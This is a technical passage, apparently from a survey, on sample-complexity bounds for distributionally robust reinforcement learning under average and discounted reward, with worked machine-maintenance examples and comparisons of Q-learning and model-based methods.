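Under "always maintain", the machine's next state is working or scrapped with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 from one state, and 0.1 and 0.9 from the other. These two distributions share 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of their probability after one step, so t = 5. Running the machine every day gives t = 3.3, so "always maintain" is the slowest policy.

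The radius has to be small enough that no model in the set forgets much more slowly than the simulator. For KL sets, the condition is

sigma ≤ p-min/(8m^2),

where m is the largest number of steps needed for any policy. For chi-square sets, the limit is p-min/(4m^2). (The paper gives p-min/(8m^2) because it uses half the chi-square.) Within these limits, the minorization time is at most 2t for every model and policy. For the machine, p-min = 0.1 and m = 1, so the KL radius can be at most 0.0125. An adversary with that radius can move a failure probability of 0.1 only to between about 0.056 and 0.151. If a process needed ten steps to forget its start, the limit would be 100 times smaller.

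Under these conditions, the reduction with gamma = 1 - 1/√N finds an epsilon-optimal policy and estimates the best robust average to within epsilon from

S A t^2 / (p-min × epsilon^2)

samples in total, up to constants and logarithms. The abstract omits the factor 1/p-min, but the theorems include it. The method does not need to know t. The constants are large: at 95 per cent confidence, the constant and logarithm in the theorem multiply the machine's sample size by about 170,000.

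Their other algorithm, called anchored, avoids discounting in name. It changes every distribution in the estimated set so that with probability x = 1/√N the process jumps to a fixed anchor state, and then solves the average-reward equation. If h is set to zero at the anchor, the equation becomes

g + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + (1 - x) × (lowest expected h at the next state) ].

This is a discounted equation with gamma = 1 - x. Its solution is h(s) = V(s) - V(anchor) and g = (1 - gamma) × V(anchor), so both algorithms choose the same actions, apart from ties, and have the same sample size guarantee.

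### Guarantees under weak communication

Lu and colleagues weakened the assumptions in September 2026. For KL and chi-square sets, the simulator only has to be weakly communicating, provided that the adversary cannot remove any of its transitions. Removing a transition of probability p takes a KL divergence of log(1/(1 - p)), which gives the condition

sigma < log(1/(1 - p-min))

for (s,a)-rectangular sets. If the actions in a state share a budget, the adversary can spend all of it on one action, so the limit is A times smaller. In the example with the two rooms, the (s,a)-rectangular limit is 0.105, exactly the radius at which the adversary can lock the door. For chi-square sets, the (s,a)-rectangular limit is p-min.

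For TV and Wasserstein sets, any positive radius is enough, and the simulator need not be weakly communicating. This is mathematically convenient but can make the robust problem very pessimistic. If the simulator has two rooms with no door between them, an ordinary learner that starts in the good room earns 1 per step forever. At a TV radius of 0.001, the adversary eventually moves the learner to the bad room and keeps it there, so the robust average is 0 from both rooms and every policy is optimal.

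Under these conditions, estimating the best robust average to within epsilon takes

S A H^2 / (p-min × epsilon^2)

samples, and learning an epsilon-optimal policy takes

S A H^2 / (p-min^2 × epsilon^2),

again without constants and logarithms. The bounds cover (s,a)-rectangular sets and sets with a shared budget, and the algorithm needs to know neither H nor p-min. The proof assumes that H is at least 1. The next table compares the guarantees for (s,a)-rectangular KL sets. The machine has a radius of 0.0125, for which H is about 3.4, and epsilon is 0.01.

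| | Chen, Wang and Si | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the simulator | Uniformly ergodic | Weakly communicating |
| Largest KL radius for the machine | 0.0125 | 0.105 |
| Samples per pair, estimating the average | 2.5 million | 1.1 million |
| Samples per pair, learning a policy | 2.5 million | 11 million |

The extra factor of 1/p-min for learning a policy seems to come from the choice of gamma. If e is the largest relative error in the estimated transition probabilities, which is of order 1/√(N × p-min), the proof bounds the policy's loss by

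H × [ 2 × (1 - gamma) + 18e + 54e^2/(1 - gamma) ].

With 1 - gamma = 1/√N, the last term is of order 1/(p-min × √N), and setting the loss equal to epsilon gives the factor 1/p-min^2. If 1 - gamma were of order e instead, all three terms would be too, and the bound would contain only 1/p-min. That choice requires a rough estimate of p-min, which the smallest observed frequency could provide. For TV uncertainty sets under the unichain condition, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* proves a rate without p-min.

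### How large the span can be

These rates are informative only if H is not too large. For TV sets, Lu and colleagues show that the equation has a solution with

H ≤ 1/sigma.

The reason is the same as for discounted reward, where the span is at most 1/(1 - gamma + gamma × sigma). This bound approaches 1/sigma as gamma approaches 1. For Wasserstein sets of order k, the bound is (c/sigma)^k, where c is the largest distance between two states and sigma is the radius after taking the k-th root.

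A two-state example attains the TV bound. A working machine earns 1 a day and never fails in the simulator, while a broken one earns nothing and is repaired by the next day with probability sigma. The simulator's long-run average is 1. The adversary makes the working machine fail with probability sigma each day and prevents all repairs, so the robust average is 0. A working machine then lasts 1/sigma days on average and earns 1 on each, so its bias is 1/sigma. At a radius of 0.001, the span is 1,000 and the average reward still falls from 1 to 0. A radius far below 1 - gamma has little effect in a discounted problem, but it can greatly change a long-run average because even a rare failure eventually happens.

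For KL and chi-square sets, the bound is exponential in the number of states:

H ≤ 2/(2 - p-min) × [ (2/p-min)^(S - 1) - 1 ].

It requires a smaller radius than the existence result, at most p-min/8 for (s,a)-rectangular KL sets. Lu and colleagues use a chain of states to show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. The top state gives a reward of 1 forever, and the others give none. From each lower state, the process moves up one state with probability p-min and otherwise falls to the bottom. Reaching the top from the bottom takes S - 1 upward moves in a row. With ten states and p-min = 0.1, that takes about a billion steps on average even in the simulator, and H is at least as large.

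## Sample size for average reward and how the radius enters

For total variation (TV) sets, theorists now know how the radius affects the number of samples needed to learn a good long-run average reward. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, by Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), gives upper and lower bounds that match up to constants and logarithms. They depend on two spans:

- **H0** is the span of the bias function in the simulator.
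- **H-sigma** is the span of the bias function in the robust problem.

If a Bellman equation has several solutions, the span means the smallest span among them. Either number counts as 1 if it is less than 1.

The bounds cover (s,a)-rectangular sets whose radii may differ between state-action pairs, as long as none exceeds sigma. They require every policy to be unichain in every model in the set. For the machine with replacements, this means that a radius shared by all state-action pairs must be below 0.1. At 0.1 or above, the set contains a model in which a maintained machine never fails and a scrapped one never gets a replacement, so there are two recurrent classes.

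### When an ordinary policy is robust enough

Let g0 be the best average reward in the simulator and h0 the corresponding bias function. Moving at most sigma of probability lowers the expected value of h0 by at most sigma × H0. A policy that takes the maximising action of the ordinary Bellman equation in every state therefore satisfies, under every model in the set,

r + (expected h0 at the next state) ≥ g0 - sigma × H0 + h0(s).

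Over a long run the h0 terms cancel, so the policy's average reward is at least g0 - sigma × H0. No policy has a robust average above g0, because the set includes the simulator itself. Hence

g0 - sigma × H0 ≤ robust average of this policy ≤ best robust average ≤ g0.

The ordinary policy therefore loses at most sigma × H0 compared with the best robust policy. If that is less than epsilon, solving the ordinary problem is enough.

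For the machine with replacements, g0 is 0.35 and H0 is 3.5. At a radius of 0.05, the lower limit is 0.35 - 0.175 = 0.175, which is exactly the robust average of "always maintain". This policy is also the best robust policy at every radius below 0.1, so a large sigma × H0 doesn't mean that the ordinary policy is bad.

The guarantee does not hold for every policy that is optimal in the simulator. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day and never fails in the simulator. If it is broken, the operator can choose a repair method that works with probability 0.5 each day or one that works with probability 0.1. Both have a long-run average of 1 in the simulator, since the machine needs at most one repair. At a TV radius of 0.01, the worst-case average is 0.98 with the faster method and 0.90 with the slower one. Only the faster method stays within the permitted loss, which is 0.02 because H0 is 2. A learner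 can avoid the slower method by solving a discounted problem, where slow repairs reduce the value of a broken machine.

A learned policy needs a safety margin, because sampling and discounting add errors of their own. Yang, Chen and Chi prove that the ordinary policy is good enough if

7 × sigma × H0 ≤ epsilon.

With H0 = 10 and epsilon = 0.01, this allows radii only up to 0.00014, so the test is most useful when the model gap is tiny or the permitted error is large. A modeller can also compute the ordinary policy's robust average and subtract it from g0. Apart from sampling error, the policy's loss is at most this difference, which never exceeds sigma × H0 if the policy takes the maximising action everywhere.

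### The matching bounds

If sigma × H0 is below about epsilon, the sample complexity is

S A × min{H0, H-sigma} / epsilon^2.

Otherwise it is

S A × ( min{H0, H-sigma} + sigma × H-sigma^2 ) / epsilon^2.

The ordinary rate for average reward is S A H0 / epsilon^2. In the first case, therefore, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms. In the second case it can need far more, because H0 does not bound H-sigma. Yang, Chen and Chi show that for any positive sigma and any two numbers of at least 1, some problem has the first number as H0 and the second as H-sigma.

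The upper bound holds for every epsilon up to 1. The lower bound requires epsilon to be at most 0.01, sigma to be at most 1/2, and both spans to be at least 4. With fewer samples than the lower bound, every method fails on some problem with probability at least 1/4. The constants in the lower bound's proof are small, between 1/256,000 and 1/8,000, so these formulas too show how the sample size scales but not how many samples are needed.

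The requirement can rise steeply near the boundary between the two cases. For sigma = 0.001, H0 = 10 and H-sigma = 1,000, sigma × H0 is 0.01. Without constants, the formulas give 100,000 samples per pair for an epsilon just above 0.01 and 10.1 million for one just below it. The theorems show that the first formula is enough for epsilon of at least 0.07 and that the second is necessary for epsilon of at most 0.0001. Between those values, the requirement lies somewhere between the two formulas, so the theorems do not locate the rise precisely.

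### Where the extra term comes from

An error in one robust backup changes the long-run average reward by that error's average over the states the process visits. The error comes from estimating an expected value of h from N samples, so it is about √(Var(h)/N), where the variance is taken under the simulator's probabilities.

Let H be the span of h. As with discounted reward, the squared values at successive steps cancel under the worst-case model, which leaves an average variance of at most 2H. But the samples come from the simulator, where the variance can be higher by up to 2 × sigma × H^2. Adding the two parts gives an error of about √((H + sigma × H^2)/N). Setting it equal to epsilon gives

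N = (H + sigma × H^2) / epsilon^2.

With H = H-sigma, this is the rate for a learner who knows nothing about H0.

The extra term matters for a machine that earns 0.625 a day while it works. In the simulator, it fails with probability 0.0075 a day and, once broken, is repaired with probability 0.055 a day. With these two states, the bias difference is the reward divided by the sum of the two probabilities, so H0 = 0.625/0.0625 = 10. Suppose engineers completely trust their measurement of the real machine's failure probability, but the repair probability may be wrong by 0.05. The adversary lowers the repair probability to 0.005, so H-sigma = 0.625/0.0125 = 50.

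In the simulator, an error of 0.0083 in the repair probability changes the average reward by about 0.01. In the robust problem, an error of 0.00033 has the same effect, because the adversary has cancelled most of the repair probability and the error is large relative to what remains. The learner still has to estimate the simulator's repair probability of 0.055, so the sampling noise is no smaller.

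The lower bound uses the same effect. Two actions lead to rewarding states with probabilities of order sigma that differ by about epsilon/H-sigma. The adversary cancels most of both probabilities, but the radius is 0 in the rewarding states, so it cannot force the process out of them. The process then stays there for on the order of H-sigma steps or longer, so the small difference in probability changes the long-run average reward by about epsilon. Detecting a difference d between probabilities of order sigma takes about sigma/d^2 samples, which is sigma × H-sigma^2 / epsilon^2 here.

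### Equal and unequal radii

This is consistent with the result of Shi and colleagues that, for discounted reward, robust learning under TV never needs more samples than ordinary learning on the hardest problems. The two theorems cover different uncertainty sets. Shi and colleagues use the same radius for every state-action pair, while the hard problems for average reward have radius 0 at many pairs. Yang, Chen and Chi note this difference and conclude that the sample complexity depends on how the modeller specifies the set.

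With one common radius, the extra term is harmless. Lu and colleagues showed that the robust span is then at most 1/sigma, and since sigma is at most 1, this still holds when H-sigma counts as at least 1. Combining the two papers gives

sigma × H-sigma^2 ≤ H-sigma.

The total is therefore at most 2 × H-sigma. H-sigma cannot be much larger than H0, a fact also needed to compare this bound with ordinary learning.

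With a common radius, the span of the robust bias function is at most 2 × H0. The worst case always puts probability sigma on the lowest-valued state and divides the other 1 - sigma among next states that the simulator allows. The first part contributes the same amount in every state, so one robust backup multiplies the span of the difference between any two lists of values by at most 1 - sigma. Applying one robust backup to h0 adds between g0 - sigma × H0 and g0 to each entry, so the span of this change is at most sigma × H0. The span of each later change is at most 1 - sigma times the span of the one before, so all the changes together have a span of at most H0. Adding them to h0, which itself has span H0, gives the robust bias function in the limit.

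It follows that with equal radii,

min{H0, H-sigma} + sigma × H-sigma^2 ≤ 3 × min{H0, H-sigma}.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, robust learning then needs at most about three times as many samples as the ordinary rate. This agrees with the discounted result. It does not show that the remaining rate is necessary when the radii are equal, because the hard problems in the lower bound do not have equal radii.

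The machine above shows how much the choice of radii matters. The next table uses sigma = 0.05, epsilon = 0.01 and H0 = 10. Its fourth column applies the formulas without constants or logarithms. The last column gives the number of samples from each state needed to estimate this machine's average reward with a standard error of 0.01.

| Radius for failures / repairs | Span | Average reward | Rate, samples per pair | Direct count for the machine |
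|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 (ordinary learning) | 10 | 0.55 | 100,000 | 6,500 |
| 0.05 / 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 150,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.01 / 0.05 | 28 | 0.14 | 490,000 | 250,000 |
| 0 / 0.05 | 50 | 0.25 | 1,350,000 | 500,000 |

In the second row, the sum is 10 + 0.05 × 10^2 = 15, and dividing by epsilon^2 gives 150,000. In the last row, it is 10 + 0.05 × 50^2 = 135, which gives 1.35 million. A problem with 100 states and 10 actions would need 150 million samples in total in one case and 1.35 billion in the other. A span of 50 is possible only with unequal radii, since a common radius of 0.05 limits it to 20. (The lower bound's condition on epsilon narrowly excludes this example. It would require an epsilon of 0.005 or less.)

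The set in the last row is the smallest of the three uncertainty sets, yet it needs the most samples. When the adversary can also cause failures, a working machine soon breaks whatever the learner does, so the starting state stops mattering sooner. The last set trusts the simulator's failure probability, so the adversary can't cause these failures and the starting state matters for longer.

Using the largest radius everywhere would again save samples, but the guaranteed average would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. A small minimum radius is a compromise. With a radius of 0.01 for failures, the machine needs roughly a third of the samples by the formula and half by the direct count, but the guaranteed average still falls to 0.14. That may be acceptable if the simulator is hard to run, but if samples are easy to get, it is better to keep the radii that the evidence supports.

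### From the discounted problem to the rate

The algorithm that attains the upper bound uses the reduction to a discounted problem from the previous section. If a policy's robust discounted value is within e of the best in every state, its robust average reward is within

(1 - gamma) × (2 × H-sigma + e)

of the best. With gamma = 1 - epsilon/(3 × H-sigma), as before, an error of e = H-sigma keeps the loss within epsilon. For H-sigma = 10 and epsilon = 0.01, the effective horizon is 3,000 and the permitted error in the discounted value is 10. Value iteration then takes tens of thousands of rounds.

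The algorithm solves the ordinary problem instead if H0 is smaller than H-sigma and 7 × sigma × H0 is at most epsilon. It then uses gamma = 1 - epsilon/(20 × H0), which gives a horizon of 20,000 when H0 = 10 and epsilon = 0.01. The longer horizon leaves room for the loss from ignoring the adversary, which can be as large as four sevenths of epsilon.

The generic rate of H-sigma/epsilon^3 would require 10 million samples per pair in the example with H-sigma = 10. Yang, Chen and Chi reduce this to 150,000 by refining the proof in three places.

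**A reference solution for the variance.** The argument above bounds the average variance by 2H, with H = H-sigma. To replace H-sigma by H0 where H0 is smaller, the proof compares the robust problem with an "anchor", a number a and a function b that satisfy

a + b(s) ≥ r(s,a') + (expected b at the next state in the simulator)

for every state s and action a'. Adding this up over T steps shows that no policy can expect to collect more than a × T plus the span of b in the simulator. This limits how long rewards can stay above average, and so how much the values can vary.

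One anchor is the simulator's own solution, a = g0 and b = h0. It adds H0 to the variance bound, plus H-sigma times the gap between g0 and the robust average. That gap is at most sigma × H0, apart from a discounting error, so when H0 is below H-sigma, the second term is at most sigma × H-sigma^2, which the rate already includes. The other anchor, a = 1 and b = 0, is always valid because no reward exceeds 1, and it adds a term of order H-sigma. Using the better anchor gives the minimum of H0 and H-sigma.

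The proof uses the spans of values instead of their full size, because discounted values can be as large as 3,000 in the example, while the best robust value has a span of at most 2 × H-sigma, or 20. The proof also involves values computed from the samples, and the spans of these values are random. It therefore uses a series of possible limits on these spans, each double the previous one. If the spans are below a given limit, the estimation errors are small, and small errors keep the spans close to 20. The proof then shows that the first limit at which this reasoning is consistent cannot be far above 20.

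**A smaller minimum sample size.** The discounted proof of Shi and colleagues needs at least about 1/(1 - gamma)^2 samples per pair, whatever the permitted error. At a horizon of 3,000, that is 9 million. The new proof replaces this with conditions that take the spans and the radius into account. Together, the three changes give the requirement

N = ( min{H0, H-sigma} + sigma × H-sigma^2 ) / ( (1 - gamma)^2 × H-sigma^2 ) + 1/(1 - gamma).

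Substituting the chosen gamma gives the rate, and the last term adds only about H-sigma/epsilon, or 1,000 samples without constants.

### Learning without knowing the spans

Without H0 and H-sigma, a learner can choose neither gamma nor between the ordinary and the robust problem in advance. The method from the previous section that tries a series of discount factors makes both choices from the data:

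1. Split the samples for each state-action pair into a nominal batch and a robust batch, each containing a constant fraction of the total.
2. From the nominal batch, compute upper limits on the average and the span of a valid anchor. With high probability, the limit on the span is at most a constant times H0.
3. For gamma = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, solve the ordinary discounted problem with the nominal batch and the robust one with the robust batch. This gives two candidate policies for each gamma.
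4. Use the robust batch to estimate the robust discounted value V of every candidate.
5. Give each candidate the score (1 - gamma) × min V minus a penalty for sampling error, and return the policy with the highest score.

The score uses the lowest entry of V because (1 - gamma) times the lowest robust discounted value never exceeds the policy's robust average reward. Subtracting the penalty makes the score a lower confidence bound on that average. For the candidates from the robust problem, the algorithm can calculate one penalty from the anchor in step 2 and another from the trivial anchor. Both are valid, so it subtracts the smaller one.

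Splitting the data makes the ordinary candidates and the anchor independent of the robust batch, so the proof can treat them as fixed when it bounds the errors in step 4. The split increases the number of samples needed by only a constant factor.

The selection works because the list of discount factors contains one whose horizon is within a factor of two of the ideal. If the ideal horizon is 3,000, the list contains 2,048 and 4,096. At a suitable discount factor, one of the two candidates has a robust average and a score that are both within a constant times epsilon of the best policy's robust average. A different policy is selected only if its score is higher, and because scores are lower bounds, its true robust average is at least as high as the first candidate's score. The algorithm therefore attains the same rate as before, up to constants and logarithms. In simulations, it switched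 from ordinary to robust candidates as sigma × H0/epsilon grew.

A simpler version uses only the robust candidates and the trivial anchor. Its rate is S A (H-sigma + sigma × H-sigma^2)/epsilon^2, which is the best possible if nothing limits H0. In the example with spans of 10 and 50, this raises the requirement only from 1.35 million to 1.75 million samples per pair. The increase is much larger when the ordinary policy is already robust enough and H-sigma is large.

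### The earlier reduction

Roch, Atia and Wang (2025), in *A Reduction Framework for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning under Average Reward*, had already converted the robust average-reward problem into a discounted one with a specific discount factor. Their rate is

S A H^2 / epsilon^2,

but H here is a different span. It is the largest span of the ordinary bias function of one robust-optimal policy, taken over every model in the uncertainty set. Yang, Chen and Chi prove that this number is never smaller than H-sigma, so their own rate is at least as good in every case, up to constants and logarithms.

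The difference can be large because the model with the largest span is not always the worst one. In the machine example with a radius of 0.05 for both failures and repairs, the set contains a model in which a working machine never fails and a broken one is repaired with probability only 0.005. The average reward in this model is 0.625, the highest possible, but its span is 0.625/0.005 = 125. The older rate then gives 156 million samples per pair instead of 150,000. If only the repair probability is uncertain, the largest span is 50, and the older rate gives 25 million samples per pair instead of 1.35 million.

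Roch and colleagues call their sample complexity near-optimal, but they had no lower bound for the robust problem to compare it with. The later lower bound supports a quadratic dependence on the span only when the radius is of constant size, the radii differ between state-action pairs, and epsilon is small. For small radii, the dependence is closer to linear.

The reduction also requires prior knowledge of problem parameters. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Roch, Atia and Wang, 2025) notes this requirement and proposes a method that needs neither this knowledge nor a stored model.

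## When the model table is too large: Q-learning and large state spaces

The plug-in method stores an estimated next-state distribution for every state-action pair. With 100,000 states and 10 actions, a full table has 100 billion entries, but there are only a million Q-values. Q-learning stores the Q-values and discards each sample after using it. It still has to sample every pair, so it does not help when the simulator is too slow for that. That case requires an assumption that lets samples from one state improve predictions about others.

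### Why Q-learning needs a correction

In ordinary Q-learning, the learner draws one next state s' for each pair and moves the Q-value a small step towards the result:

new Q(s,a) = (1 - x) × Q(s,a) + x × [ r(s,a) + gamma × V(s') ].

Here V(s') is the largest Q-value in s', and x is the step size. A single V(s') can be far from the expected next value, but these errors cancel over many updates.

In robust Q-learning, the sampling errors don't cancel, because a worst case estimated from a few samples is too high on average. Liu, Bai and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (2022) that with one sample per update and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) set, the learner would be doing ordinary Q-learning, whatever the radius. R-contamination does not have this problem.

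### The multilevel Monte Carlo correction

For KL sets, Liu and colleagues remove the bias by varying the number of samples at random. For each state-action pair, every update takes four steps:

1. Draw a level n = 0, 1, 2, ... with probability g × (1 - g)^n, where g is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
2. Draw 2^(n+1) next states from the simulator.
3. Estimate the worst case from all these samples, from the odd-numbered half and from the even-numbered half. Let D be the first estimate minus the average of the two half-sample estimates.
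4. Divide D by the probability of level n, add the value of the first sampled state, and use the result in place of V(s').

On average, D is the change in the plug-in estimate when the number of samples doubles from 2^n to 2^(n+1). Dividing by the probability of the level makes up for how rarely that level occurs. The average result is therefore the one-sample estimate, plus the change from one sample to two, from two to four, and so on, and this infinite sum equals the exact worst case. In the earlier KL example, with next states worth 10, 6 and 0 and a radius of 0.2, the running sum starts at 7.40, falls to 6.46 after one doubling and converges to 5.25.

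Individual estimates can be far off. Let g = 0.625, and suppose the learner draws level 0 and sees states worth 10 and 0. The worst-case value estimated from both is 1.95, and the single-sample estimates average 5, so D is -3.05, which becomes -4.88 when divided by 0.625. The final estimate is 5.12 if the state worth 10 came first and -4.88 if it came second, although no state is worth less than 0.

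The choice of g determines whether the method is practical. The average number of samples per estimate is 2g/(2g - 1), which is 5 for g = 0.625. The average is infinite for any g up to 1/2, because high levels occur too often. Liu and colleagues proved convergence only for g below 1/2, so every update covered by their theorem needs infinitely many samples on average.

A larger g makes high levels rarer but multiplies D by a larger number when they do occur. The variance stays finite only if D shrinks fast enough. The frequencies in the whole batch are the average of those in the two halves, so any part of the estimate that is linear in the frequencies cancels in D. If the worst case varies smoothly with the probabilities, the remainder is of order 1/2^n. The variance is then a sum of terms proportional to

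1 / (4 × (1 - g))^n,

which is finite for g below 3/4. If the worst case has a kink, D can be as large as order 1/√(2^n), and a finite variance again requires g below 1/2.

*A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* therefore takes g between 1/2 and 3/4 and keeps the worst case smooth by limiting the radius so that 1 - e^(-sigma) ≤ p-min/2. For a machine with a failure probability of 0.1, the adversary can then raise that probability to at most 0.21.

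Even with g = 0.625, about 55 in a million estimates need 2,048 samples or more. With 2,048 samples, D is only about 0.001 in the KL example, but the learner multiplies it by 29,000, so a single estimate can be off by tens. The learner has to take small steps to average out such errors.

Liu and colleagues tested several values of g on a stock-control problem with a radius of 1. All of them gave the same policy after about 1,850 rounds. The runs with g = 0.49 used 3.0 million samples on average, while those with g = 0.6, which their theorem does not cover, used 0.8 million.

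### From multilevel estimates to variance reduction

With the multilevel estimate, *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* gives the first finite bound for robust learning without a stored model. Up to constants and logarithms, the learner needs on average at most

S A / ( (1 - gamma)^5 × epsilon^2 × p-min^6 × sigma^4 )

samples to learn the robust Q-values to within epsilon. Since sigma can be at most about p-min/2, the factors with p-min and sigma together contribute at least about 16/p-min^10. The authors expect that the true requirement stays bounded as sigma approaches 0, where the problem becomes ordinary Q-learning.

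The same four authors improved the bound in *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* by accepting some bias and controlling its size. Their simpler algorithm draws a fixed batch of n samples per pair in each round, applies the plug-in estimate and discards the batch. After k rounds, the error is at most of order

1/((1 - gamma)^3 k) + 1/(p-min^3 (1 - gamma)^2 n) + 1/(p-min (1 - gamma)^(5/2) √(nk)).

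The first term is the remaining effect of the initial guess, the middle term is the bias, and the last is random error, which averages out over the rounds. More rounds do not reduce the bias, so the batches have to be large. With gamma = 0.99, p-min = 0.05 and epsilon = 1, the formula gives a million rounds of 80 million samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The variance-reduced algorithm divides the rounds into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the learner takes its current Q-values as a reference and estimates their robust backup from a very large batch. In every later round of the epoch, it replaces the plain estimate by

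(backup of current Q) - (backup of reference Q) + (large-batch backup of reference Q).

The first two backups use the same small batch. The current and reference values are close, so most of the error in these two backups cancels. Each epoch halves the error and needs a large batch four times the size of the previous epoch's. Seven epochs reduce the error from 100 to below 1, and the learner can run more epochs later for higher accuracy.

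The next table compares the bounds for gamma = 0.99, p-min = 0.05, sigma = 0.002 and epsilon = 1, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Formula divided by S A / epsilon^2 | Samples per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Q-learning | 1 / (p-min^6 sigma^4 (1 - gamma)^5) | 4 × 10^28 |
| Q-learning with fixed batches | 1 / (p-min^3 (1 - gamma)^5) | 8 × 10^13 |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | 1 / (p-min^3 (1 - gamma)^4) | 8 × 10^11 |
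| Plug-in method | see the section on KL sets | 6 × 10^6 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, no adversary | 1 / (1 - gamma)^4 | 1 × 10^8 |

By these bounds, the best robust Q-learning method needs about 140,000 times as many samples as the plug-in method. The real difference may be much smaller, because these are only upper bounds for the robust methods. In the experiments, variance reduction did best. The multilevel method did slightly better on average than Q-learning with fixed batches, but its error varied more. Ordinary Q-learning also needs more samples than the plug-in method on the hardest problems, as Gen Li and coauthors showed in 2021, but variance reduction closes that gap.

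The improved bounds hold only when the radius sigma is below p-min/24. Within that limit, an adversary can raise the machine's failure probability from 0.1 to only about 0.128. The algorithms also converged in tests at a radius of 0.1, well above the limit. For chi-square sets, the bound with variance reduction has a milder factor of 1/p-min^2 and allows radii up to p-min.

The memory saving is smallest where the bounds are most favourable. If p-min is 0.05, each pair has at most 20 possible next states, so a table that stores only the non-zero entries is at most 20 times as large as the list of Q-values. If each pair can lead to 1,000 states, the saving is much larger, but p-min is then at most 0.001 and the factor 1/p-min^3 is at least a billion.

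### Average reward by Halpern iteration

Under average reward, a robust backup never moves two lists of values further apart, but it may not bring them closer together. Roch and colleagues handle this with Halpern iteration, a method from optimisation that pulls the values back towards their starting point after every backup:

Q_k = 2/(k + 2) × Q_0 + k/(k + 2) × (backup of Q_(k-1)).

If Q_0 is zero, this multiplies the k-th backup by k/(k + 2), which acts like a discount factor that rises towards 1. Plain value iteration never converges in the earlier example of a process that alternates between rewards of 1 and 0. Halpern iteration gives bias differences of 1/3, 1/3, 2/5, 2/5, 3/7, 3/7 and so on in that example, which converge to the correct value of 1/2.

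The greedy policy's loss is at most the span of the difference between Q and its backup. This span falls below epsilon after about H/epsilon rounds, where H is the largest span of the bias function over the optimal policies and their worst-case models. Estimating every backup from scratch would take about H^2/epsilon^2 samples per state-action pair in each round, or about H^3/epsilon^3 per pair over all rounds.

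The algorithm avoids this by keeping a running estimate of the backup and adding only the change since the previous round. It estimates that change by applying the new and the old values to the same samples. By round k the values change by only about H/k, so later rounds need fewer samples. The total is

S A × C × H^2 / epsilon^2,

where C is the number of samples in one call to a "sampling oracle", a procedure that estimates worst-case values with a bias of at most epsilon/16. For R-contamination, one sample is enough, so C = 1. A plain KL or chi-square estimate has a bias of order 1/N, which makes C of order 1/epsilon and the total of order 1/epsilon^3.

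Roch and colleagues reduce the bias by combining estimates from batches of different sizes. For example, doubling the estimate from a batch of 2N samples and subtracting the estimate from a batch of N cancels the part of the bias proportional to 1/N. Using more batch sizes also cancels terms in higher powers of 1/N. With constants set to one, their formulas give 56 samples per call at epsilon = 0.01 and 320 at epsilon = 0.0001, compared with 100 and 10,000 for the plain estimate. They state a rate of S A H^2 / epsilon^(2 + o(1)), where o(1) is an extra exponent that vanishes as epsilon shrinks.

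However, this construction seems to leave some of the bias in place. For KL, it combines the batches separately for each value of the penalty lambda and then takes the maximum over lambda. The maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average even when each estimate is unbiased. In the KL example, the plug-in bias is about 2/N. By direct calculation, about 1.5/N of this comes from the logarithm in the dual formula and 0.5/N from the choice of lambda. The weights cancel only the first part, and the bias bound of Roch and colleagues has no term for the second. If the second part remains, C is again of order 1/epsilon and the total is of order 1/epsilon^3.

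Taking the maximum over lambda for each batch size before combining the batches might solve this. In the KL example, the average estimates of 7.40 from one sample and 6.46 from two would then combine to 5.52, much closer to the correct 5.25.

The theorem requires every policy to be irreducible in every model in the set. The number of rounds depends on H, but a variant that repeatedly doubles a guess for H does not require its value in advance.

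### Average-reward Q-learning and actor-critic methods

Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recover a contraction under three assumptions. The process must be irreducible and aperiodic (not cycling with a fixed period) under every deterministic policy. After some fixed number of steps, the state distributions from any two starting states must overlap by some minimum amount, even if the policy changes at every step. The radius must also be small enough that every model in the set keeps some overlap.

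The machine with replacements has an overlap of at least 0.2 after one step, which gives the contraction factor of 0.8 found earlier. A total variation (TV) adversary can shift each distribution by the radius sigma, so some overlap remains if sigma is below 0.1. The alternating process has no overlap, so this method does not cover it.

The Q-learning algorithm updates every pair in each round and then subtracts the Q-value of one fixed pair from all the others, which stops the values from drifting upwards. It needs of order S A / epsilon^2 samples for R-contamination, TV and Wasserstein sets. This leaves out constants that depend on the contraction. Roch and colleagues give the rate as

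S A t^2 / ( (1 - c)^2 × epsilon^2 ),

where t is the mixing time and c the contraction factor. They object that c can be arbitrarily close to 1. For c = 0.8 the contraction adds a factor of 25, but for c = 0.999 it adds a factor of a million.

For TV and Wasserstein sets, the algorithm uses multilevel estimates with a cap on the level. If level n has probability proportional to 1/2^n, every level adds about the same amount to the average number of samples, so the average grows only in proportion to the cap, although a single estimate can take exponentially many samples. This seems to explain why the two papers disagree. Roch and colleagues argue that capped estimates lead to a rate of 1/epsilon^3, but they count the largest number of samples a call can take. Xu and colleagues obtain 1/epsilon^2 with additional logarithms.

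Their actor-critic method alternates between a critic, which estimates the robust Q-values of the current policy, and an actor, which shifts probability towards the actions with higher estimates. The number of policy changes grows only as log(1/epsilon). With R-contamination, the method needs on the order of S A / epsilon^2 samples, but with TV and Wasserstein sets the bound is (S A)^2 / epsilon^2. For 100 states and 10 actions, the latter bound is 1,000 times the one for Q-learning, ignoring constants.

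### When sampling every pair is too expensive

All these methods need samples from every state-action pair. That is impossible for a robot arm with eight continuous state variables, where even ten levels per variable would give 100 million states. Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, avoid counting states by assuming that similar states and actions have similar outcomes. In their model,

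next state = f(s,a) + noise,

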